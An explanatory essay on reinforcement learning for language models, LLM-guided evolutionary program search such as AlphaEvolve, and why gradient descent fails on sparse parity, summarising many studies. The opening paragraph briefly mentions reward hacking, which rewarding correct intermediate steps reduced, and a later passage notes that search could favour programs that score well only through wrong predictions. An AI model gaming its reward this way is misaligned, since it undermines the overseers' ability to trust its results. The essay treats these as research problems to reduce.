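One way to locate the decisive choice is to restart an attempt from partway through. If 8 of 16 fresh continuations succeed from just before a step, and only 2 of 16 succeed from just after it, that step was probably a mistake. But this takes 32 extra partial attempts to judge one step. Another way is to reward correct intermediate steps. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using artificial arithmetic problems whose correct steps they knew. Rewarding those steps reduced reward hacking and improved accuracy, but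 for most real tasks nobody has a list of the correct steps.

### How much a pass or fail reveals

A pass-or-fail result usually carries far less than its maximum of one bit. If the program succeeds with probability p, the average is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits per attempt. The table gives this for several success rates, along with the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains no success.

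| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Groups of 16 with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.002% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 18.5% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 85.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 98.4% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, it takes about 88 attempts to get one bit of information, and a single word of text often provides more. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails, because all the rewards equal the mean. The same is true when every attempt succeeds, so a problem that the model solves 99.9% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 0.1% of the time.

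### Making successes less rare

Graded rewards are the most direct remedy. In the task with 10 choices, rewarding each right choice would let a program find the right choices one at a time, in about 40 tries total, or four per choice. Partial credit is less reliable in practice, as the median task showed.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested reinforcement learning on puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about factories that sort robots. They invented a text language for the factories, so no model could have seen solutions in it. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of the problems in 128 attempts each, and reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve it. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000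 passing every test.

Training succeeded when it started with the graded reward and then switched to pass-or-fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved the whole family. The graded reward had apparently brought the model to a region where complete solutions were rare but possible. After the switch, programs that passed many tests without being close to correct no longer earned a reward.

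A curriculum puts easier problems first. In the 10-choice task, a developer could make the first nine choices for the program, so that it succeeds one time in four, and then leave it one more choice each time it has learned the ones it already makes. Zhang and colleagues pretrained a small model, with 100 million weights, on problems of 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and then tested how the difficulty of the problems used in reinforcement learning affected the results. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, raised the share of harder problems that it solved at least once in 128 attempts. Training on problems inside the pretraining range or far beyond it brought no such gain. The researchers recommend training on problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and choosing new ones as it improves.

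Self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Karpathy mentioned, started from random play and practised only against itself. Two equal players each win about half the time, so every game supplies close to one bit of information, whether both are beginners or both are stronger than any human. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But self-play needs a contest and a rule that determines who wins, and writing an essay or making a medical diagnosis has neither.

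For language models, the most important remedy is to start with a pretrained model, which can raise the success rate from too low to learn from to high enough to be useful. Even a little exposure to a type of problem during pretraining seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues set their arithmetic problems in a new kind of story, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill if the new stories made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. When they made up 1%, with only the simplest problems included, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

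Developers can also prepare the model further before reinforcement learning. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), researchers first trained a model on its own solutions, written using 16 strategies, and then applied reinforcement learning. Averaged over several benchmarks, the model solved 48.1% of problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 44.2% for reinforcement learning alone.

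### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If the model must succeed before it can learn, reinforcement learning may only make it do more often what it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training adds abilities, the trained model should still solve more problems than the original model when k is large.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the opposite. On six sets of mathematics problems, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion against versions trained further with reinforcement learning. They also tested models on programming and on questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original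 models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose the original model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, for an average of 16%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0, so the average rises to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

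With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. The original model had solved seven AIME problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Excluding one unclear case, five of the remaining six had at least one correct derivation. The curves also crossed in programming, where guesses rarely pass the tests. A model trained on a stronger model's solutions stayed ahead of the original at every k, so further training can expand the range of problems a model solves when it brings in new material from outside the model.

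In reply, ProRL, a project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer, reported that it does extend the range of solvable problems. According to Sun and colleagues, the evidence comes from tasks on which the original model did poorly, particularly two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. Their own Manufactoria result goes further, since staged reinforcement learning took the model from no successes to nearly 100%. Zero successes in 128 attempts on each of 100 problems could still mean a success rate of up to about 1 in 4,000, but ordinary reinforcement learning couldn't make use of successes that rare, if there were any.

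Studies from 2026 mostly support Yue and colleagues on familiar mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a small experiment with a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model, training raised accuracy on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but the original model solved more problems than the trained one when both had 64 attempts.

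*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights with the original models they were trained from. Each model made eight attempts at each mathematics and physics problem. The original models already reasoned at length before answering, and they often ran out of tokens. Yang split each gain into finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the original had finished and got wrong all eight times. Where the original often ran out of tokens, finishing made up most of the change, and a larger token limit closed most of that gap without training. Where the original had enough tokens, the gain came from being right more often. Newly solved problems, minus those lost, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any problem set. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about five held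 up when Yang drew new samples or read the solutions.

One of the models Yang tested was the second version of ProRL. On physics problems, at the token limit used in its training, its entire gain came from finishing more of its answers. This weakens the case that long training widens a model's abilities in general, but it doesn't show whether long training does so on the letter puzzles, which Yang didn't test.

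Tasks with several rounds of interaction might be different, because a program can use what it finds in one round to decide what to do in the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts before training and 81 after. They call this a genuine expansion, but the model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems unrelated to the training, the same model gained three and lost three. The contrast with imitation is more convincing, because a copy trained on expert solutions to the same questions solved only 73. The reinforcement-trained model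 solved nine questions that the copy didn't, and the copy solved one that the reinforcement-trained model didn't.

The outcome also depends on what the model has already learned. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model, which improved its results on school mathematics with either 1 or 32 attempts. When the same model was first trained on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still improved its results with 1 attempt but worsened them with 32. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning taught a model to chain three to five steps if the model had already seen chains of two. Without those examples, the model didn't improve, even though it knew each step separately. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) found the same for combinations of two operations, though *Select and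 Improve* notes an earlier study in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve every problem, and no ability would ever be new. "New" therefore has to mean that the model couldn't solve the problem before within some practical number of attempts. I think the evidence favours Yue and colleagues for problems like those in the pretraining data, at least in models of up to 32 billion weights. For unfamiliar tasks that the model can occasionally solve, or that offer partial credit, reinforcement learning can take the model well beyond what it would achieve through repeated attempts without that training.

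Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability in practice, even when the model could already do each step of a task. If a task takes 100 steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time, it completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about nine times in ten.

### Building environments

A program can learn only from the situations and rewards its environment supplies, so much of the work is building environments. In the passage Willison quoted, Karpathy described the question as how far an AI can "practice" something. A textbook with 500 exercises soon stops being useful for practice, so builders write generators that produce new problems and a way to check the answers.

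Sun and colleagues show several ways to do this. For tasks about bouncing balls, the generator varies the shape of the container, the speeds and the gravity, and a physics simulator computes where the ball ends up. For competitive programming, a language model puts a new story around an existing problem, and a slow but simple solution confirms that the tests are still right. For database questions, a language model writes a query, the computer runs it, and the model then writes a question that the result answers.

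Generated problems are limited to the kinds their generator can produce. After training on the ball tasks, models did well on harder versions of the same tasks and on some combinations of them. They did badly on problems that required a different kind of insight, such as noticing that a particular starting position makes the motion repeat forever.

As of late 2026, the environments used to train openly released models are still concentrated in areas where answers are easy to check. All 20 models Yang examined had trained on competition mathematics. Wherever the developers stated the mix, physics made up at most about 1% of the training problems, except in ProRL's second version, which included a broader range of science. Yet more practice might help in physics. Among the answers they completed, five of the starting models got 85–91% right on a standard mathematics set, but only 21–56% on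 physics. Solving a physics problem requires deciding which principles and effects matter, and careful algebra can't correct a wrong choice.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that AI systems are approaching the limit of what they can learn from human data in fields such as mathematics, programming and science, because that data doesn't contain discoveries beyond current knowledge. They expect future systems to learn mostly from their own interactions, over months or years rather than in short, separate exchanges. Rewards would come from measurable consequences in the world instead of a person's opinion of an answer. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof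 checker.

AlphaProof is a favourable case, since a proof checker is fast and exact and can start again at any time. Silver and Sutton imagine an assistant that improves someone's fitness and is rewarded based on measurements such as heart rate and sleep. If a change of routine takes a month to show an effect, the assistant gets 12 results a year from each person, and nobody can reset the person to try a different routine from the same starting point. Silver and Sutton suggest that such systems would learn to predict the consequences of their actions and use the predictions to plan. That would reduce the number of real attempts, but the systems would have to learn to predict from experience, and the search could favour programs that score well only because the predictions are wrong.

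## Searching program code with a language model

AutoML-Zero tested trillions of candidates, partly because it changed its programs at random. A language model trained on a lot of code can suggest changes that a programmer might try, so a search that uses one can succeed with far fewer candidates. Google DeepMind used this idea in two well-known systems, FunSearch (2023) and its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025).

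### The loop

A person supplies a simple starting program, an evaluator and some instructions. Lin, Nian and Fang (2026), in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, divide the rest into five steps, which the system repeats until its budget runs out:

1. Pick a stored program to change (the parent), along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Put their code and scores into a prompt.
3. Ask the language model for a changed version of the parent (the child).
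4. Run the evaluator on the child.
5. Store the child if it is useful, and update the rules for picking the next parent.

The language model's weights stay the same throughout, so only the stored programs improve. The result is ordinary code that runs without the model.

FunSearch worked on a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite a whole file of several hundred lines, in any programming language, and needs only thousands of samples. AlphaEvolve also benefits from larger models, which FunSearch did not, according to a comparison by AlphaEvolve's developers that Georgiev and colleagues reproduce. FunSearch's prompts contained little besides earlier solutions, while AlphaEvolve's include much more context and feedback.

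### Twenty-six circles in a square

One of AlphaEvolve's test problems is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached a sum of 2.635. In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (2026) ran the same problem with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and a simplified "greedy" loop. The loop stores only the best program so far. The model proposes one change to it per round, and the changed program replaces it only if it scores higher. They divided every sum by 2.635, so a score of 1 matches AlphaEvolve.

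In one run, the early programs placed the circles in rows of 6, 5, 6, 5 and 4, all the same size, and the best of them scored 0.56. In round 13 the model kept the rows but passed them as a starting point to an optimizer from SciPy, a standard Python library. The optimizer shifts the centres and changes the radii while keeping the circles apart and inside the square. The score jumped to 0.84. By round 24, after three more accepted changes, it was 0.998, and small refinements then brought the total to 2.636. (Other systems had also slightly passed 2.635 by then.)

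Another run with identical settings spent 437 rounds on row layouts. It reached 0.67 in round 88, stayed there for 233 rounds, climbed to 0.82 and got stuck again. In round 438 the model wrote a program that called SciPy and scored 0.98. No row layout in any run scored above about 0.89, because equal circles leave unused space in the corners and at the ends of rows.

### Why a model's edits are better guesses

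The name of the SciPy routine, "scipy.optimize.minimize", is 23 characters long. Typing 23 of the 95 printable characters at random would produce it about once in 10^45 attempts. Random mutation does better if it picks from a list of whole instructions, as AutoML-Zero did, but the designer has to put the right instruction on the list.

This shortens the search in the same way as Schmidhuber's short names for useful routines. If a model produces an optimizer once in every 100 edits, needing that idea lengthens the search about as much as seven extra bits of program would in Levin's method. This helps only with ideas that the model is likely to produce. An idea it would produce once in a billion edits would still take too long to find.

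Georgiev and colleagues give another reason to search through programs instead of changing the circles or other objects directly. Many of the best mathematical objects are highly regular, so a short program can produce them, and often many different programs can. An irregular object that is hard to improve but isn't one of the best may have no short program that produces it, so a search through short programs is less likely to get stuck on it.

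They also found a way to compensate for the slowness of language models. In what they call search mode, each candidate is itself a search program. It has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and its score is the quality of what it finds. One slow call to the model can lead to millions of fast trials. Programs that search widely tend to score best early on, and programs that make fine adjustments tend to score best later. However, the final object comes from a chain of specialised programs, which can be hard to interpret.

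The team also reports that experts in a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than non-experts did. For one problem about sets of points over finite number systems, AlphaEvolve found only weak constructions until the team told it how small a set was possible. It then found much better ones immediately and eventually reached that size.

A stronger model isn't always worth its price. The team compared two models, one of which cost about 15 times as much as the other for input and 30 times as much for output. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed only about twice as many calls, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only the expensive model sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in the cheap one, perhaps because the cheap model's suggestions, though generally worse,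 were more varied.

### Separate populations and archives

A greedy loop discards any new idea whose first version scores worse than the current best program. Suppose the best program uses a row layout and scores 0.82. The model then writes its first program with an optimizer, but gives the optimizer a poor starting point, and the program scores 0.6. The loop rejects it, even though one more edit might have raised its score to 0.98.

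Most systems therefore keep several populations, often called islands, which develop mostly on their own and exchange programs from time to time. A weak new program on one island doesn't have to compete with the best program on another. Another method, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into a grid by features other than their score and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. When programs are sorted by length, a short program competes only with other short programs.

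With several populations, the system also has to decide which one gets the next round. AdaEvolve, a 2026 system that Lin and colleagues build on, keeps a running value G for each population and updates it after every round:

new G = ρ × old G + (1 − ρ) × (gain in score)²

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly old gains fade. If ρ is 0.9 and G starts at 0, a gain of 0.3 raises G to 0.009. After 20 rounds without progress, G falls to about 0.001. AdaEvolve uses G to decide how to search, instead of relying on settings that someone must tune by hand for each problem.

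Keeping several populations can lower scores when the budget is small. With Qwen3-8B and 512 calls per run, the greedy loop averaged 0.9985 on the circles, while OpenEvolve, an open-source system with islands, averaged 0.83 with the same prompt. The greedy figure appears to be for the best of about ten ways to divide the calls, which biases it upward, but the gap is large. On another task with the larger Qwen3-14B, OpenEvolve scored higher, at 0.995 against 0.982.

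### AlphaEvolve's record

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, having tried it on more than 50 open problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. By its developers' account, as republished on the technology site BestHub, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%, which would be about ten improvements for 50 problems.

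Georgiev and colleagues ran a broader test of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, though it was not fully independent because one of the four authors also worked on the original system. They included both solved and open problems, and reported where AlphaEvolve fell short of known results. They think experts could probably have matched some of its improvements with older methods. AlphaEvolve's advantage was quick setup, usually no more than a few hours per problem, which let a small team try many. In their experience, it is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new idea.

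A year after the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) stated that Google had deployed algorithms optimized by the system across critical parts of its infrastructure. It also described uses in physics and electricity grids. According to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), who manage products at Google, the company offered the system to cloud customers as a private preview in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026. Both sources are the developer's own accounts.

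Other groups have published open-source versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine with equal budgets. Xing and colleagues point out that *CodeEvolve* reported only its best runs. When they averaged ten runs with Qwen3-8B and 512 calls each, CodeEvolve scored below both rivals on all three of their tasks. Part of ShinkaEvolve's lead on the circle-packing task may come from its prompt, which tells the model to consider SciPy.

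A system's best result is a poor guide to how a single run will perform. FunSearch's developers reported that 4 of 140 runs succeeded, but few reports on later systems include a success rate.

### Ten runs with the same settings

To see how much luck matters, Xing and colleagues ran the greedy loop ten times on each task, with Qwen3-8B and 512 rounds per run. On the circle task, nine runs ended above 0.99. Results varied much more on the task of placing 16 points so that the shortest distance between any two is as large as possible relative to the longest. Three runs ended at about 0.96, and the other seven between 0.58 and 0.95.

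The three good runs found a simple design with 5 points on an inner ring and 11 on an outer ring. Six of the other seven used a SciPy optimizer, which had solved the circle problem but here tended to stop at arrangements where one pair of points was much too close together. One run accepted such a program in round 8, with a score of 0.67, and then rejected every change for the remaining 504 rounds.

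The third task was to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. One run reached a score of 0.95 and another stopped at 0.26. The program in the second run applied a fixed penalty for each point outside the triangle, which did not indicate to its optimizer which way to move the point to bring it back in. Of the next 466 children, 465 scored zero.

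In all three tasks, the result depended largely on which kind of program the run settled on early. The models were small, with at most 14 billion weights, and a stronger model might make good choices more often. But the greedy rule would still make it hard to recover from a bad one.

### Edits that return to the same programs

A loop that keeps only high-scoring programs will narrow its search. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested whether the language model narrows it too. They removed the scores, asked a model to change a program, accepted any valid program it returned, and repeated this 300 times.

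The programs were written in a small language for controlling an agent on a grid, with commands such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left". The researchers counted distinct programs and distinct skeletons, which are programs with the details removed. Changing "turn left" to "turn right" makes a new program with the same skeleton.

They ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 instructions and three starting programs. The typical chain visited about ten skeletons in 300 steps. As a control, they replaced random parts of the same starting programs with random code. Those chains visited about 143 skeletons each, so the programming language allowed much more variety than the model produced.

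The wording of the instruction greatly affected how many skeletons the chains visited. With "Generate a program with a small mutation applied", 30 repeated chains visited an average of only 1.7 skeletons. With "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications", the average was 140, about the same as for random changes. It was hard to predict which instructions would work, since some that meant nearly the same thing gave very different results.

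The variety of programs also depended on the model. The researchers tried seven models with four instructions each. In its narrowest chain, Claude Sonnet 4 produced 6 programs with a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced as many as 301 programs with 225 skeletons. The researchers ran only one chain for each combination, so the ranking is uncertain, but both models tested with and without reasoning produced more variety with reasoning.

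Real searches also revisit old code. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs of 100 rounds each from OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX. The runs used five models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google on 16 tasks, six in mathematics and ten from programming contests. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted from the same lineage, usually about five rounds earlier.

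This share grew in 118 of the 121 runs, and the pattern appeared with every system and model. Some growth is expected because deleted lines accumulate, and restoring one can be the right way to undo a bad edit. But some of that effort probably went into retrying things that had already failed.

### Which edits raised the score

Pelleriti and colleagues also had a language model sort every edit into one or more of nine types. The most common type was adjusting numbers, such as a step size or a number of repeats. But edits that brought in an outside library had 3.6 times the odds of raising the score, compared with other edits. If other edits raised the score 20% of the time, for example, these would raise it about 47% of the time. Edits that made the program faster or changed its overall design had about 1.6 times the odds.

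The finding about libraries is consistent with the circle results, but it rests on 104 edits, and library edits were the one type on which the model's labels didn't agree well with a human's. A library's value also depends on the task, as the results for the 16 points showed. Number changes had some value too, since they were more common among edits that set a new best score than among edits in general.

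To separate the two kinds of progress, the team took 36 programs from the middle of mathematics runs, froze their design and tuned only their numbers with a standard optimizer. Tuning improved 22 of them, using 24 evaluations per program. The team compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the whole run, and 13 did at least as well. On one problem about placing points in a triangle, the full run reached 0.52 after 100 rounds, while an earlier program reached 0.89 after tuning.

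In many of these runs, the language model seems to have found the useful design fairly early and then used its later calls for work that a method needing less compute could do. The best final programs were only about four to six edits away from the starting program, so most of the 100 rounds went into branches that didn't lead to them. Nobody can tell beforehand which branches those will be, so some of that effort was unavoidable.

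The team also tried to repeat 36 breakthroughs, in which a run had reached a new best score, by giving the model the same prompt ten times for each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached about 76% of the original score. A breakthrough therefore depends partly on luck, even with the right parent program and prompt.

### Many candidates, one design

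A search can keep producing new programs and still be stuck on one idea. *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (Ran, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looks for this problem in three kinds of task: designing molecules, choosing a few nodes that track the state of a whole network, and writing fast code for graphics chips. The experiments used four search systems, and the main one ran with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

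They counted designs in a way that takes account of how common each one is. For molecules, a design is the core structure to which the other parts attach. If a share p of the best candidates uses a given design, the effective number of designs is

exp(−the sum, over all designs, of p × ln(p))

If 49 of 50 molecules have one core and the last has another, the effective number is about 1.1.

In the main system's molecule runs, the effective number of cores among the best 50 molecules fell from about 40 to between 1.2 and 2.6, depending on the model. The molecules still differed a good deal in their other parts, so a simple measure of variety would not have shown most of this decline. None of the 20 runs found a molecule that scored above 4.3, although the best known molecule scores 4.7.

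Narrowing is harmless if the search has found the right design. The team therefore called a search collapsed only if it had narrowed, stopped improving early, and remained far from a known good solution. Of 161 runs, 55% met all three conditions, and another 23% showed weaker evidence of collapse. The team chose the cut-offs for these conditions, and different ones could change the shares.

Two controls support the distinction. For a social network of 62 dolphins, a computer can check every possible set of four dolphins, and the main system's average error was within 5% of the best possible. For a simple graphics-chip operation, nearly all the runs settled on one or two designs, but their code took less than half as long to run as an expert's. None of these runs counted as collapsed under the test.

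The usual remedy is to add variety. On the molecules, the team tried more random sampling, proposals that ignore the stored candidates, web searches, two language models working together, and a system that trains one of its models during the search. The average best score rose from 4.03 to between 4.05 and 4.29, and only 4 of 65 runs exceeded 4.6. 54% of the runs still showed strong evidence of collapse. More varied suggestions don't help much if the search keeps only the ones that resemble its current best.

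The graphics-chip runs suggest how this happens. When the first version of a new design beat the current best, the search produced dozens more programs with that design. When the first version was slower, the search often dropped the design after a few tries, even when it was the one experts use. This is only a correlation, since some designs that start badly are bad.

The team also gave the models a hint naming the design to use. This raised DeepSeek's average on molecules from 4.00 to 4.70, equal to the best known result, and also helped Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.4 improved only when it got the hint from the start, and Qwen didn't improve at all. For the graphics-chip code, naming the expert's design at the start made the results about 17% slower on average, while a general warning to try something fundamentally different made them about 17% faster. A model may adopt a better design but be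 unable to implement it well.

### More runs or longer runs

Three of Xing's ten runs on the 16 points found the two-ring design. If each run has a 30% chance of finding it, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five runs will. But splitting a budget of 512 calls among five runs gives each only about 100, so the split helps only if successful runs find the design early. One of the three had found it by round 19. On the triangle task, by contrast, the best run needed 42 rounds to write its first valid program and reached 0.95 only in round 470.

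Xing and colleagues also tested the extreme case, in which the model makes 512 separate edits to the starting program and never builds on any of them. For the 16 points, the best of these edits averaged 0.94, higher than the average of the ten long runs. On the triangle task, it averaged only 0.34, against 0.67 for the best mix of separate tries and successive rounds. Separate tries are good for finding a design that long runs can then refine.

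A compromise is to start several runs and give more calls to the promising ones. Xing and colleagues did this with ten runs and a rule that also gives some calls to runs that have had fewer. On the triangle task with Qwen3-8B, the most successful version averaged 0.87, compared with 0.74 for ShinkaEvolve, the best of the existing systems, but the standard error was 0.17, so the gap could be chance. Dividing the calls among the ten runs at random averaged 0.72, and on the 16-point task it beat all the more sophisticated rules. The results therefore support starting several runs more strongly than they support any particular way of choosing between them. Between 5 and 20 runs usually worked best, while 50 left too few calls for each.

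Running more threads in parallel also saves time but not money. When Georgiev and colleagues increased the number of parallel threads from 2 to 20, AlphaEvolve beat the previous record much sooner but used more language model calls in total.

### When to restart

If a developer had restarted every greedy run that went 100 rounds without improvement, the 16-point run stuck at 0.67 would have stopped in round 108, freeing 404 rounds. The slow circle run would have stopped in round 188, before its breakthrough in round 438. That would probably have been the right decision too, because every other circle run found SciPy sooner. But a limit of 40 rounds would have ended the best triangle run before it produced anything valid.

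A flat score alone doesn't show that a search is stuck, so it helps to look at what the recent candidates have in common. If they all use the same design and remain well below a known solution, a fresh start makes sense. An open problem may have no known solution to compare with, and then nobody can be sure whether the search is stuck or finished. If nearly all the candidates score zero, as in the failed triangle run, the program or the evaluator probably needs checking first.

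Tuning the numbers in an earlier program is another test that needs few evaluations. If 24 evaluations are enough for it to match the current best, the recent rounds have added little besides tuning. The developer can then leave tuning to an optimizer and ask the language model for different designs. Gurkan's test is useful even before the search begins, because running a few chains without scores shows whether an instruction leads the model to vary its designs.

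A search may also stall because the prompt leaves out what earlier edits did. Lin and colleagues added a record of which functions each edit changed and how every measurement changed afterward. They tested it with a 35-billion-weight Qwen3.6 model on twelve datasets, searching for programs that rank documents for difficult search questions. On ten of the datasets, the search reached AdaEvolve's final score, typically after 31 of 100 rounds. On new questions, its programs scored 7% higher on average. On the circles, where there is less to keep track of, it did about as well as existing methods.

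Sometimes the developer has to change the search itself. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, searched for a rule that decides which parts of a long text a language model can drop from its working memory. Rules in the first search could use five features of each token, and the best one scored 76.9 on a standard test. Two new starting programs raised the best score to 83.0 and then 83.6. The team took the small second gain as a sign that the features were the problem, so they didn't just run more rounds.

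Letting the rule take the user's question into account brought the score to 85.5. But these searches had only tested rules that dropped 12% of the memory, and when 83% was dropped, the rule did about 40 points worse than existing methods. The team then chose new features, wrote a new starting program and ran the search with 83% dropped. The final rule scored 91.4 at that level and used none of the original five features. The new starting program scored about 91.2 before the search changed it, so nearly all of that last improvement came from the people who redesigned the search.

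## When a good program exists but the search cannot reach it

A search can stall even when its space contains a perfect program and the developer has plenty of examples. The standard case is a version of parity in which the search has to find a secret subset of the n input bits. The answer is yes if an odd number of the bits in that subset are 1. A small network can compute the answer for any subset. But there are 2^n subsets, too many to try one by one when n is large, so the search needs some sign that it is getting closer.

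### Wrong subsets all score the same

Suppose there are three bits and the secret subset is the first two. The table shows the right answers (1 means yes) next to the answers from three wrong subsets.

| Input | First two bits (right) | First bit | All three bits | Third bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
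| 101 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each wrong subset gives the right answer on exactly four of the eight inputs. Two subsets disagree on an input when the bits that belong to only one of them contain an odd number of 1s. Flipping one of those bits switches that number between odd and even, so the two subsets disagree on exactly half of all inputs, however many bits there are. With 20 bits, the correct subset therefore scores 100% and the other 1,048,575 all score 50%, whether they are wrong about one bit or all 20.

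### Solving for the subset

The examples do contain the answer, and a method from school algebra can extract it. Let s₁ be 1 if the first bit belongs to the secret subset and 0 if it doesn't, and define s₂ and s₃ in the same way. Each example then gives an equation in which only odd and even matter:

- Input 101 has the answer yes, so s₁ + s₃ is odd.
- Input 110 has the answer no, so s₁ + s₂ is even.
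- Input 111 has the answer no, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even.

Comparing the last two equations gives s₃ = 0. The first then gives s₁ = 1, and the second gives s₂ = 1, so the subset is the first two bits.

This method, Gaussian elimination, needs n equations that don't follow from one another, and random examples supply them quickly. With n + 10 examples, the chance that a second subset also fits is less than one in a thousand. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) gives the running time as about n³ steps, which for 1,000 bits is a billion simple operations. But if a fixed share of the answers are wrong, say 10%, the equations contradict each other, and nobody knows a fast way to recover the subset.

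### How little the gradient depends on the target

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah tried gradient descent on the same problem. For inputs of n bits, their network had one layer of 10n units between input and output, which is enough to represent the parity of any subset. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing in any reasonable time.

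Their explanation starts from the slope of the loss. Write the right answer y(x) as +1 or −1, let f(x) be the network's output, and let g(x) be the change in that output per unit change in some weight. If the loss is half the squared difference, its slope for that weight is

average of f(x) × g(x) − average of y(x) × g(x)

where both averages run over all inputs. Only the second average depends on the secret subset.

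Any two parities agree on exactly half the inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and g can't be strongly correlated with many of them at once. In fact, there is an exact budget:

the sum, over all 2^n subsets, of (average of y(x) × g(x))² = average of g(x)²

For a typical subset, the squared average is therefore only 1/2^n of the average of g(x)². Taking the square root shows that the part of the slope that depends on the target is about one part in 33,000 of the typical size of g for 30 bits, and one part in 4 billion for 64 bits. The argument doesn't depend on the network's design, so a deeper or wider network has the same problem.

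Batches also add sampling noise, which shrinks only with the square root of the batch size. The useful part of the slope therefore stands out only in a batch of around 2^n examples, where 2^n is the number of possible inputs.

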